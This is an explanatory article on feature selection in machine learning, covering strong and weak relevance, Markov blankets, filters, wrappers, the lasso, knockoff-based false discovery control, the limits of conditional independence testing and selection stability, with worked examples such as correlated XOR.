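# Pruning irrelevant input features to find what a model depends on

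## What does it mean for an input to be irrelevant?

Feature selection means choosing some of the variables available to a machine-learning system and discarding the rest. People mostly do it to get more accurate models from limited data, or to have fewer variables to collect and store. They can also remove or scramble a variable in a trained model and see what happens to the output, which gives evidence about what the model depends on. This evidence needs careful interpretation, because "this variable doesn't matter" can mean several different things.

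Most of the work concerns classifiers, which are rules that take a description of a case and return one of a fixed set of labels. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, give the example of medical diagnosis: the description contains a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and the label records whether a physician found heart disease. Each item in the description is an input feature. A learning algorithm, or learner, uses training data (here a table of past patients and their labels) to produce a classifier for patients who are not in the table. Suppose the table also records each patient's weight a second time, in pounds instead of kilograms, along with a social security number and whether the patient's fingers have tar stains from smoking.

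Suppose someone knows the exact probability of heart disease for every combination of feature values. Their most accurate rule, called the Bayes classifier, is to give each patient the more probable label. It still makes mistakes, since one of two patients with identical feature values may have heart disease while the other does not, but no other rule using the same features is more accurate. Extra features never make it less accurate, so in theory there is no reason to drop any. Real learners have a finite table of data instead of the true probabilities, and finding the rule that best fits even that table is usually computationally intractable, so they use approximations. Because of both limitations, a superfluous input can reduce their accuracy.

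### Three separate questions

An input can be irrelevant because it carries no information about the label, because a particular model doesn't use it, or because the model shouldn't use it. For a program that predicts heart disease, the first depends on whether blood pressure is related to the disease in patients, and the second on whether the program's output responds to blood pressure. Whether it should respond is a judgment about what the program is for.

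*Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) defines a feature as relevant to a classifier if replacing its value with a fresh random draw of the same feature, while keeping all other inputs fixed, has a nonzero probability of changing the classifier's answer. This definition covers whether the classifier uses the feature and does not involve the true label.

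An input can carry information that a model ignores. Weight in pounds is as informative as weight in kilograms, but a model needs only one of them and may never use the other. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) gives a similar example from genetics. Correlated genes that hold the same information are equally important to a scientist studying a disease, but an engineer trying to understand a predictive model cares only about the ones the model uses, which may be a small portion of them.

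A model can also use irrelevant features. Kohavi and John ran C4.5, a program that learns decision trees (flowcharts that test one feature at a time), on an artificial problem called Monk1, in which three of the six features are irrelevant by construction. Five of the tree's 15 internal nodes tested irrelevant features. The tree got 24.3% of cases wrong, compared with 11.1% when C4.5 received only the three relevant features. The social security number is a more extreme case. It uniquely identifies every patient in the training table, so a learner can use it to reproduce every label there, but it is almost useless for new patients. Kohavi and John point out that an algorithm seeking the smallest set of features that fits the training data would pick only that number.

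Knowing that an input is informative, or that a model uses it, doesn't settle whether the model should use it. *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection* (Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a heavy smoker's tar-stained finger, which predicts heart attacks and lung cancer, although washing off the stain prevents neither. A hospital may have good reason to use the stain to identify who is at risk, but a doctor deciding what to treat does not.

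*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) treats fairness criteria as different answers to one question: in which sense should a protected attribute, such as sex, be irrelevant? Demographic parity requires that the predictions be statistically independent of the attribute. Counterfactual fairness requires that an intervention on the attribute leave the distribution of predictions unchanged. These requirements can conflict with the naive one that the model not receive the attribute. For example, a lender's model that never receives the applicant's sex may still approve men and women at different rates if it relies on occupation.

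### Strong and weak relevance

The standard vocabulary for the question of information comes from John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, and Kohavi and John developed it three years later. Write Y for the label, Xᵢ for one feature and Sᵢ for all the other features together. Then Xᵢ is *strongly relevant* if there are values xᵢ, y and sᵢ, with p(Xᵢ = xᵢ, Sᵢ = sᵢ) > 0, for which

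p(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Sᵢ = sᵢ) ≠ p(Y = y | Sᵢ = sᵢ).

In words, even someone who already knows every other feature learns something about the label from this one. A feature is *weakly relevant* if it is not strongly relevant but there is some subset S′ᵢ of the other features, possibly empty, and some values that can occur together, for which

p(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, S′ᵢ = s′ᵢ) ≠ p(Y = y | S′ᵢ = s′ᵢ).

A weakly relevant feature adds information once certain other features are removed. A feature that is neither strongly nor weakly relevant is *irrelevant*, meaning it adds nothing no matter which other features are known. In the patient table, the two weight columns are at best weakly relevant, since each makes the other redundant, and a social security number issued at random is irrelevant.

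Why two degrees? John and colleagues had a small example, the correlated XOR problem, that defeated the definitions then in use. XOR, or exclusive or, equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are five features, each 0 or 1. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, X₅ is always the opposite of X₃, and the label is X₁ XOR X₂. That leaves eight possible cases, all equally likely:

| X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | X₅ | Y |
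|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X₁ is indispensable. X₂ and X₄ hold the same information, so either can be removed, but not both. X₃ and X₅ have nothing to do with the label. A useful definition of irrelevance should reflect all three facts.

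Almuallim and Dietterich had called a feature relevant if it appears in every Boolean formula that expresses the label. Here one can write the label with either X₂ or the negation of X₄, so neither appears in every formula and only X₁ counts as relevant. But X₁ alone predicts the label no better than chance, so the other four features cannot all be dropped.

Gennari and colleagues looked for features whose values vary systematically with the label, which Kohavi and John formalize as p(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ) ≠ p(Y = y). By that test, no feature in the table is relevant, because the label is 1 exactly half the time whether a column's value is 0 or 1. The dependence shows up only when one looks at two columns together.

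An obvious fix is to call Xᵢ relevant if knowing its value changes the joint probability of the label and all the other features. Under this definition, every feature is relevant, since knowing any single value rules out four of the eight rows. X₃ counts as relevant only because it reveals X₅, which doesn't help predict the label.

The remaining definition uses the formula for strong relevance as the full definition of relevance. Under it, only X₁ is relevant. X₂ and X₄ both fail because, when either is tested, the other is still among the remaining features.

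Using two degrees of relevance classifies the features in the example correctly. X₁ is strongly relevant. X₂ is weakly relevant because the label is equally likely to be either value given only X₁, and adding X₂ determines it. X₄ is weakly relevant for the same reason, and X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. Ordinary data preparation also produces redundant columns, much like the exact opposites in this example. A color with four possible values is commonly given to a neural network as four 0/1 columns, exactly one of which is 1. Any three of them determine the fourth, so a test that leaves out one column at a time will show that none of the four matters, even if color alone determines the label.

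Kohavi and John also describe a feature as strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the Bayes classifier less accurate. Nilsson and colleagues show that this is not quite equivalent to the formula. Suppose a single feature x lies between 0 and 1, and the probability of a positive label is x/2. The probability depends on x, so x is strongly relevant by the formula. But the probability never exceeds one half, so the Bayes classifier always predicts "negative", and removing x doesn't reduce its accuracy. Kohavi and John's statement that a Bayes classifier must use all strongly relevant features is therefore wrong in general. The discrepancy disappears if the output is a probability instead of a class label. For example, a blood test result that raises a patient's estimated risk from 5% to 30% matters to a physician, even though it would not change a yes/no prediction.

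### The Markov blanket

It helps to draw the variables as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences and no loops. The graph and its probabilities together form a Bayesian network. Suppose smoking contributes to heart disease and stains the fingers, heart disease causes chest pain, and a strained muscle can also cause chest pain.

The Markov blanket of the label is the smallest set of features that, once known, makes the remaining features uninformative about the label. (Some writers call any sufficient set a blanket and the smallest one a Markov boundary.) In a faithful network, a condition explained below, the blanket consists of the label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. For heart disease, these are smoking, chest pain and the strained muscle. The strained muscle has no connection with the heart, but it belongs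 in the blanket because, in a patient with chest pain, it offers another explanation for the pain and so lowers the probability of heart disease. The stain is not in the blanket because it adds no information about heart disease once we know whether the patient smokes.

Tsamardinos and Aliferis (2003), in *Towards Principled Feature Selection*, connected the Markov blanket to the definitions of relevance. They assume faithfulness, which means that some graph accounts for every independence in the data, so no two variables look unrelated only by numerical coincidence. Under that assumption, the Markov blanket is unique and consists of exactly the strongly relevant features. Aliferis and colleagues explain that the graph also shows which of the other features are weakly relevant and which are irrelevant. Weakly relevant features are outside the blanket but connected to the label by a chain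 of arrows pointing in any direction, while irrelevant features have no such connection.

Whether a feature is relevant, and how strongly, depends on which other columns are in the table. If smoking had not been recorded, the finger stain would become strongly relevant, even though its actual relationship to heart disease would be the same.

The faithfulness assumption rules out some distributions, including XOR. Pellet and Elisseeff (2008), in *Using Markov Blankets for Causal Structure Learning*, use XOR as their example of a distribution in which every pair of variables looks independent even though each variable is determined by the others together. In the correlated version, both {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₄} are smallest sufficient sets, so there is no unique blanket, and the only strongly relevant feature, X₁, is not sufficient by itself. Pellet and Elisseeff note that without faithfulness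 the strongly relevant set can even be empty while weakly relevant features exist. Two exact copies of one informative column are enough to cause this.

Nilsson and colleagues proved the equivalence under the milder condition that the data distribution is strictly positive, which roughly means that every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring. Plain XOR of two independent inputs meets this condition, but correlated XOR does not, since only eight of the 32 combinations of its five features ever occur. Nilsson and colleagues argue that most practical data meet the condition because measurement noise breaks up exact copies. In one of their examples, X₁ is the label, coded as −1 or +1, plus noise, and X₂ is X₁ plus further noise. X₂ tracks the label well, yet the probability of the label given both features depends only on X₁. The researchers also prove that the Bayes classifier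 never needs a weakly relevant feature when the data distribution is strictly positive.

### Relevant features and useful features

For a real learner, unlike a Bayes classifier, a relevant feature can fail to be useful and an irrelevant one can be useful. Kohavi and John define the optimal feature subset for a given learner and dataset as the one that gives the learner's most accurate classifier, and they describe two cases in which this subset differs from the set of relevant features.

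A feature that always equals 1 is irrelevant by any definition, since a constant carries no information. Yet removing it can make a classifier useless. A perceptron multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and, in this example, answers "yes" if the total exceeds zero. If blood pressure is the only input, the perceptron gives every patient the same answer, because blood pressure is always positive and so the total always has the same sign. Adding the constant as a second input fixes this. With a weight of 1 on blood pressure and −140 on the constant, the perceptron answers "yes" only for pressures above 140. It can't set this threshold without the constant, which would be lost if all irrelevant features were removed.

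In the other case, the features are relevant but the learner should still drop them. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be independent fair coin flips, and let the label be 1 if X₃ is 1 or if X₁ and X₂ are both 1. All three features are strongly relevant. But suppose the learner can only express conjunctions, rules of the form "this and that". The rule "X₃" alone is 87.5% accurate, and no conjunction does better. Adding X₁ to the rule, making it "X₁ and X₃", lowers the accuracy to 62.5%.

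Kohavi and John think that cases like the constant input are rare and that irrelevant features should generally be removed. It is more common for a relevant feature to be better left out. Kohavi and Sommerfield (1995), in *Feature Subset Selection Using the Wrapper Method*, observe that even a learner that would find the best rule with unlimited data may do better on a finite sample if it ignores some relevant features. Tsamardinos and Aliferis concluded, as Aliferis and colleagues later summarized, that no definition of relevance can pick out the best features without reference to the learner and the measure of performance. The Markov blanket is the best choice only if the learner can learn the label's probabilities from it and the goal is to get those probabilities exactly right with as few features as possible.

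### When the data change or someone tampers with them

The definitions above describe a single, fixed distribution. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If smokers switch to products that leave no tar, a stained finger stops predicting heart disease, and a classifier that relied on it gets worse. The stained finger is a *spurious feature*, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data through a link that may not hold elsewhere. A spurious feature can still be strongly relevant in the training data.

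A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about another variable that is missing or removed. In a table with no column for smoking, the stain is a proxy for smoking. Raskutti and colleagues give one test for proxies that measures relevance to the protected attribute instead of the label. A feature counts as a proxy if it still carries information about the attribute once all the other features are known. This test has the same weakness as strong relevance. If two columns carry the same information about the attribute, neither adds anything once the other is known, so both pass as harmless.

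The terms for deliberate interference are fairly settled. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. In an *evasion attack*, the model is already in use, and the attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, as when an applicant for insurance scrubs the tar off before the medical examination. In a *poisoning attack*, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by inserting or altering training records. Poisoning can corrupt the choice of features as well as the classifier, because a meaningless column will look relevant if it agrees with the label in enough false records.

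## How do selection algorithms decide which inputs to drop?

The definitions of relevance refer to true probabilities, but a selection algorithm has only a finite table of data. Selection algorithms fall into three families. A filter scores the features before anyone trains a model. A wrapper trains a model on many different subsets of the features and compares the results. An embedded method drops features while it trains a single model. Any of them can keep a useless feature that happens to match the label in the table, so statisticians have developed ways to limit the share of kept features that are useless.

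### Filters

The simplest filter scores each feature separately, sorts the scores and keeps the features at the top. A common score is mutual information, which measures how far a feature and the label are from being independent. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give it for a feature X with a limited number of values as

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

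where the sum runs over all pairs of a feature value x and a label y. If the two are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), every logarithm is zero and so is the score. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fully determines a fair yes/no label scores 1 bit. In practice the probabilities are frequencies in the table. A feature with four values and a label with three classes already require 12 joint counts, and a continuous feature has to be cut into intervals or smoothed first. Ranking is still very cheap, since it takes one score per feature and a sort. Guyon and Elisseeff's main example is gene-expression data, with 6,000 to 60,000 variables and often fewer than 100 patients.

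One-at-a-time scoring fails on the correlated XOR table from the previous section. No single column changes the odds of the label, so each combination of a column's value and a label has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 times 1/2. The mutual information is therefore zero for all five features, and the ranking can't separate the indispensable X₁ from the irrelevant X₃. X₁ and X₂ score one bit when treated as a single variable with four values. A filter could score every pair of features, but 10,000 features make about 50 million pairs, and pair scores would still fail to identify the relevant features if the label were the XOR of three inputs.

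The Relief algorithm avoids this problem by comparing whole cases. It picks a case at random and finds the most similar case with the same label (the near-hit) and the most similar case with the other label (the near-miss). A feature gains weight if its value differs in the near-miss and loses weight if its value differs in the near-hit. In the first row of the XOR table, the near-hit differs in X₃ and X₅, and the near-miss differs only in X₁. All the other rows give the same pattern. On average, X₁ gets +1, X₃ and X₅ get −1, and X₂ and X₄ get 0.

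In their experiments, Kohavi and John removed features with weights below zero. Here that rule would discard exactly the two irrelevant features, but X₂ and X₄ would both narrowly pass the cutoff, when one of them is enough. Relief does not check for redundancy, and in real data many features have some correlation with the label. Kohavi and John found that Relief's random choice of cases made its rankings unreliable unless it drew two to three times as many cases as the table contained, so they wrote a version that uses every case once.

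Almuallim and Dietterich's FOCUS algorithm looks for the smallest sufficient set instead. It tries each feature alone, then every pair, then every triple, and stops at the first set for which no two training cases have the same feature values but different labels. On the XOR table it would correctly stop at a pair, either X₁ and X₂ or X₁ and X₄. On the table of heart patients, though, it makes the mistake described in the previous section. It stops at the first step with the social security number and discards age, weight and blood pressure.

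One way to penalize complicated columns is to split the patient's identifying number into 30 yes/no columns, but Kohavi and John point out that FOCUS will still choose it if the correct diagnosis requires more than 30 other yes/no columns. Two measurements recorded with 16 bits of precision each would require 32 such columns. A short list of features does not prevent a model from memorizing the training data if one of the features identifies the patient. Checking the chosen features on patients left out of the search would expose the mistake.

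### Wrappers

A wrapper makes that kind of check for every subset it considers. It usually relies on five-fold cross-validation: split the table into five parts, train on four, measure accuracy on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Since n features have 2ⁿ subsets, and 30 features already have more than a billion, wrappers rarely try them all. Forward selection starts with no features and adds one at a time. Backward elimination works in the other direction:

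1. Start with all n features and estimate the learner's accuracy.
2. Leave out each remaining feature in turn, retrain, and estimate the accuracy again.
3. Permanently drop the feature whose absence gives the best accuracy, provided this is no worse than before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every possible removal lowers the accuracy.

If the procedure runs to the end, it evaluates about n²/2 subsets. One of Kohavi and John's datasets, on DNA sequences, has 180 features, which means roughly 16,000 subsets and, with five-fold cross-validation, 81,000 training runs.

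Recursive feature elimination saves most of this work by relying on the model's own weights to choose what to drop:

1. Train a model on all the remaining features.
2. Rank the features by their weight in the model, such as the absolute size of their coefficients in a linear classifier.
3. Drop the lowest-ranked feature, or a fixed share of the features.
4. Repeat until the desired number remains.

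For a gene-expression table with 7,129 columns, an algorithm that retrains the model after each round of elimination needs 7,129 training runs if it drops one feature per round and 13 if it drops half. Backward elimination could require evaluating 25 million subsets. Retraining matters when features are redundant. A model often splits the weight between two near-copies of an informative column, which makes both look unimportant. Once one is removed, the next model can give the whole weight to the other. Dropping half the features at once may remove both copies in the same round.

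The direction of the search matters too. Kohavi and John built an artificial problem called Corral, in which the label is 1 if A₀ and A₁ are both 1 or if B₀ and B₁ are both 1. A fifth feature is random, and a sixth matches the label 75% of the time. With all six features, the tree learner ID3 classified every test case correctly. When forward selection chose the features, ID3's accuracy fell to 75%. The search picked the sixth feature first, then stopped because adding any other single feature didn't improve the result. On three other artificial problems, the search selected no features, so the classifier always predicted the most common label.

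Backward elimination handles such interactions better because it starts with all the interacting features present. If the label is X₁ XOR X₂, removing either input reduces accuracy to chance, while removing a random column doesn't affect it. In the correlated version, where X₄ duplicates X₂, the procedure can remove either duplicate without losing accuracy, but removing the other as well would reduce accuracy to chance. Which one it keeps depends only on how the program breaks ties. Kohavi and John mostly searched forward anyway, because models with few features train much faster, and got better results from a best-first search, which returns to earlier subsets when its current path stops improving.

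### Embedded methods

The best-known embedded method is the lasso, which Tibshirani introduced in 1996. It fits a linear model and charges a price for every coefficient:

minimize ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼbⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

Here xᵢⱼ is feature j of case i, bⱼ is that feature's coefficient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the coefficients. For classification, a loss suited to yes/no labels usually replaces the squared error. A feature whose coefficient is exactly zero has no effect on the output and can be dropped.

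The reason that coefficients become exactly zero is easiest to see when the columns are uncorrelated and scaled to length 1. Each coefficient can then be found separately. If zⱼ is the coefficient that ordinary least squares would give, the lasso's answer is

bⱼ = sign(zⱼ) · max(|zⱼ| − λ, 0).

Under the soft-thresholding rule, the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient toward zero by λ and stops at zero. Suppose λ is 1 and least squares gives three features the coefficients 3, −1.5 and 0.4. The lasso changes them to 2, −0.5 and 0, which drops the third feature. A penalty of (λ/2) Σ bⱼ² would instead halve the coefficients to 1.5, −0.75 and 0.2, and would drop nothing. The squared penalty flattens out near zero, so setting a tiny coefficient to exactly zero reduces the penalty by less than it increases the error. The lasso penalty keeps the same slope all the way to zero, so it can remove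 small coefficients entirely.

Redundant features also cause trouble for the lasso. Suppose two columns record a patient's weight, one in kilograms and the other in pounds. The numbers in pounds are about 2.2 times as large, so the same prediction requires a smaller coefficient and incurs a smaller penalty. The lasso therefore keeps pounds and drops kilograms, only because of the unit. People usually avoid this by rescaling all columns to the same spread, but then the two columns are identical and the penalty is the same however the coefficient is divided between them. According to *Distributionally Robust Feature Selection* (Swaroop, Krishnamurti and Wilder, 2025), Zhao and Yu showed that some patterns of correlation can keep the lasso from consistently finding the right variables. The same kind of penalty can also prune the inputs of a neural network. An attacker who controls some training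 rows may be able to change which coefficients stay nonzero.

Decision trees allow another form of embedded pruning. In an *oblivious* decision tree, all nodes at the same level test the same feature, for example smoking at the top, blood pressure at both nodes below and age at all four nodes below those. *Pruning Irrelevant Features from Oblivious Decision Trees* (Langley and Sage, 1994) presents OBLIVION, an algorithm that starts with a full tree containing every feature. It tries removing each feature in turn and estimates the accuracy of each smaller tree by cross-validation. It keeps the best smaller tree and repeats the process if that tree makes no more errors than the current one, and otherwise stops. This search is backward elimination, so one could equally call OBLIVION a wrapper. The number of trees it evaluates grows with the square of the number of features.

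The order of the levels does not matter, because each path through the tree amounts to a rule that checks all the remaining features. When a new case matches no rule exactly, OBLIVION uses the closest rules. Langley and Sage realized that this is the same as ignoring the pruned features and applying the nearest-neighbor method, which gives a new case the label of the most similar training cases.

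Langley and Sage tested OBLIVION on artificial problems with added irrelevant features. In one, the label is positive if three features A, B and C are all true or all false. No single feature predicts this label, much as in XOR. They measured how many training cases each method needed to reach 95% accuracy. For nearest neighbor, this number appeared to grow exponentially with the number of irrelevant features. For the tree learner C4.5, it also appeared to grow exponentially on problems of this kind, but it grew only linearly on simple conjunctions. For OBLIVION, it appeared to grow linearly on all of the problems.

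The advantage disappeared on six real datasets, where C4.5 always did at least as well. On four of them (voting records, mushrooms, DNA promoters and breast cancer), all three methods learned equally fast. Since irrelevant features should have slowed nearest neighbor, Langley and Sage inferred that the unused features in those datasets were probably redundant. Nearest neighbor did worst on chess endgames and on a task of predicting a word's meaning class, which suggests that those two datasets contain features that are irrelevant rather than redundant.

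### Controlling false selections

If 1,000 irrelevant features go through a test that has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each one, about 50 will pass. Forward selection makes this worse by retesting every rejected feature at each step. To reduce these errors, *Forward-Backward Selection with Early Dropping* proposes setting aside any feature that looks independent of the label given the features selected so far. This algorithm performs 10 to 100 times fewer tests and selects fewer variables. But it relies on the faithfulness assumption from the previous section, so with XOR it would set aside both inputs at the first step.

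Another approach is to add features that are known to be useless and see whether they get selected. Guyon and Elisseeff recommend using these random *probes* to decide when to stop forward selection: once columns of random numbers are selected, the remaining real features are probably no better. The T-Rex selector turns this into a method with a guarantee. It runs many forward selections, each with a fresh set of random columns, stops them early and combines the results. *Virtual Dummies* (Koka, Machkour and colleagues, 2026) made it practical for genetic studies. With half a million people and a million genetic variants, storing the random columns for a single run would take more than 4 terabytes. The paper showed that forward selection never uses most of those numbers and that the ones it does use can be generated when needed, which reduces the memory to a few hundred megabytes.

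The guarantee limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of mistakes among the selected features. For example, if a procedure with a 10% limit selects 100 features, at most about 10 of them should be false discoveries (Barber and Candès, 2014, *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*).

Comparing features with columns of random numbers can keep features that add no information. Tar-stained fingers, for example, tell us nothing more about heart disease once we know whether the patient smokes, but they are correlated with the disease and would outscore almost any random column. Knockoffs provide a fairer comparison. A feature's knockoff is an artificial column that has the same relationship to all the other features as the original, but no connection of its own with the label. The knockoff of the stain is as closely associated with smoking as the stain is, so the real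 stain has no advantage over it.

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, state two requirements for the copies. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, and whoever makes the knockoffs must not look at the label. If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution with covariances Σⱼₖ, one can draw knockoffs that have the same covariances among themselves and satisfy

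cov(Xⱼ, X̃ₖ) = Σⱼₖ for j ≠ k, and cov(Xⱼ, X̃ⱼ) = Σⱼⱼ − sⱼ,

where X̃ⱼ is the knockoff of Xⱼ. The number sⱼ controls how different the copy is from the original, within the limits that keep the covariances mathematically possible. For other distributions, one can construct the copies one at a time. Draw X̃₁ from the distribution of X₁ given all the other features, then X̃₂ from the distribution of X₂ given the other features and X̃₁, and so on.

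The next step is to train a model on the originals and the copies together and compute a score for each pair. With the lasso, a natural choice is

Wⱼ = |coefficient of Xⱼ| − |coefficient of X̃ⱼ|.

Other measures of importance work too, provided that swapping the two columns reverses the sign of Wⱼ. If Xⱼ adds nothing to the other features, it is interchangeable with its copy, and its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to chance. The procedure selects every feature with Wⱼ ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

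(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

and q is the chosen limit on the false discovery rate. Ramdas (2026), in *The stable false discovery rate*, has an example with 14 features. Nine of the scores are positive (4, 3.5, 3, 2.6, 2.4, 2.2, 1.86, 1.24 and 0.55) and five are negative (−1.55, −0.9, −0.65, −0.5 and −0.35).

| Threshold t | Scores ≥ t | Scores ≤ −t | Estimated false share |
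|--|--|--|--|
| 2.2 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 1.86 | 7 | 0 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| 1.55 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 1.24 | 8 | 1 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 2 | 3/8 = 0.38 |

With a limit of 20%, the threshold is 1.86 and the procedure selects seven features. If the limit were 10%, the procedure would select either at least ten features or none, because of the added 1 in the numerator.

Candès and colleagues proved that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below q for any sample size and any relationship between the features and the label. The guarantee holds even if the model that supplies the scores is wrong, although the method will find fewer relevant features with a bad model. In a reanalysis of genetic data on Crohn's disease, the method made twice as many discoveries as the original study.

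A "false" discovery here is any feature that adds nothing once all the others are known, so weakly relevant features count as false along with irrelevant ones. In one of Candès and colleagues' examples, X₃ equals X₁ − X₂ and the label depends on X₁ + X₂. Any two of the three features contain all the information, so selecting any of them is a mistake by this definition. Adding a little noise to X₃ would make X₁ and X₂ true discoveries.

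The guarantee also assumes that the joint distribution of the features is known. This is realistic in some genetic experiments, where the researchers control the crosses, or when there is a lot of unlabeled data. *SelectPFN* (2026) notes that error control is only approximate when the knockoffs come from an estimated distribution. The knockoffs also double the number of inputs, which *Model Selection for SLOPE Models* (2026) lists among the main limitations.

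### Two limits of principle

A search can fail because there are too many subsets to check. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 features out of 100. Swaroop and colleagues cite a 1995 proof by Natarajan that finding the best set of at most k features is NP-hard even for a linear model, so an algorithm that always found the best set quickly would also give fast solutions to a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. This is a worst-case result, and many real datasets are easier. The lasso avoids the difficulty by solving a different problem, limiting the total size of the coefficients instead of their number.

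The other limit would remain even with unlimited computing power. Deciding whether a feature X is strongly relevant requires testing whether the label Y is independent of X given the other features Z. A test is valid at the 5% level if it reports a dependence at most 5% of the time when X and Y are independent given Z. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that a test valid at this level for all continuous distributions also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time, however large the sample. Ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time would do as well. Only Z has to be continuous, so the theorem applies to classification with a yes/no label.

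*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why conditional independence is hard to test. Let C be a random number, and let A and B each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus their own independent noise. Given C, A carries no further information about B. But unless someone checks that digit, A and B will seem strongly related and C will seem unrelated to either. Shah and Peters proved that for any test and any real dependence, there is a disguised case of independence like this one that the test can't distinguish from the real dependence. A test that detects the real dependence will therefore also report dependence in the disguised case, where there is none.

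A negative result from a universally valid test therefore gives no useful evidence that a feature is irrelevant, because the test would return the same result at least 95% of the time even if the feature were strongly relevant. Shah and Peters also showed that some undetectable dependences are far from every case of independence, so the problem is not limited to weak dependences.

Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee than full validity. For each fixed distribution, their rate of false alarms will eventually settle at 5% or below as the data grow. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) settled an open question by proving that no such test can also eventually detect every dependence. For any such test, there are dependences that it detects barely more often than it raises false alarms, no matter how much data it gets. Sutherland also constructed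 a test that does better than chance against every dependence and, given enough data, reliably detects those above a strength chosen in advance. Tests with this weaker guarantee can therefore be used to look for substantial dependence, but not to establish that there is none.

Further assumptions make the problem solvable. If Z has only a few possible values, one can split the table by value and test within each group. One can also assume that the distributions of X and Y change smoothly with Z, or that the distribution of X given Z is known, as knockoffs do to avoid the theorem. He et al. found that common tests fail in practice because of ordinary estimation errors rather than hidden digits. The tests first estimate how X and Y each depend on Z, and errors in those estimates can look like a direct link between X and Y. For example, if the estimates understate the effect of smoking on both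 stained fingers and heart disease, the stains will seem directly linked to heart disease.

### Why the chosen set changes from run to run

Ramdas measured how much a list of selected features depends on decisions that an analyst could reasonably make either way. The data were 7,129 gene-expression measurements from each of 38 leukemia patients, 27 with one form of the disease and 11 with another. Ramdas ran 120 analyses, each of which tested every measurement separately with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate. The analyses differed in how they treated faint signals, which of two standard tests they used, and whether they included 80%, 90% or all of the patients. The resulting lists ranged from 178 to 951 measurements. Only 66 measurements appeared on every list, 2,408 appeared on some but not all, and 4,655 appeared on none.

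Measurements that the analyses selected more consistently also replicated more often. Ramdas scored each measurement from 0 to 1 for how persistently it was selected, then checked the results in a separate group of 34 patients. In that group, 51.3% of the measurements with scores above 0.75 replicated, compared with 5.5% of those with scores of 0.25 or less.

Methods that consider features jointly can also be unstable because they can swap one correlated feature for another with almost no loss in performance. In simulations with the lasso, *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) found that removing the correlations beforehand made the selected sets much more consistent. In *TangledFeatures* (2025), a study of protein structure, recursive feature elimination often kept different redundant distances across resampled datasets.

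*A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) measured how consistently selection methods choose the same codes for predicting opioid use disorder from medical records. The researchers resampled the training data, selected the top 100 diagnosis codes each time and computed the Jaccard similarity of the lists, which is the number of codes on both lists divided by the number on either. The elastic net, a relative of the lasso that adds a squared penalty, averaged 0.689, so two lists typically shared about 82 of their 100 codes. A score based on an approximation to neural networks reached 0.983, or about 99 shared codes. High similarity does not show that the codes are the right ones, since a rule that always picked the first 100 columns would score 1.

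A common response is *stability selection*, which repeats the selection on many random subsamples and keeps only the features that are selected often. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a software tool, requires a feature to be selected in at least 70% of the runs. This removes many features selected by chance, but it can also remove informative ones. If two near-copies of an informative feature are each selected in half the runs, both fall short of 70% and their information is lost. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) proposes comparing the information in the selected sets instead of counting feature names. For forward selection, *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) recommends considering only a random subset of the features. Smaller subsets gave more stable selections, although instability can still build up over many steps.

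Counting how often each feature is selected has another flaw, which Ramdas demonstrated with ten relevant features and 90 irrelevant ones that rise and fall together. Each run selects either the ten relevant features or, one time in ten, all 100. The false discovery rate of a run is 9%, within the 10% limit. If 12 of 120 runs select everything, each relevant feature has a frequency of 1 and each irrelevant one a frequency of 0.1, but the 90 irrelevant features' frequencies add up to 9, out of a total of 19. A laboratory that divided its follow-up work in proportion to these frequencies would devote almost half of it to irrelevant features. Ramdas instead divides each selection by the number of features selected in that run before averaging, so that long lists don't count for more. The irrelevant features' share drops to 9%, and Ramdas proved that on average it never exceeds the average false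 discovery rate of the individual runs.

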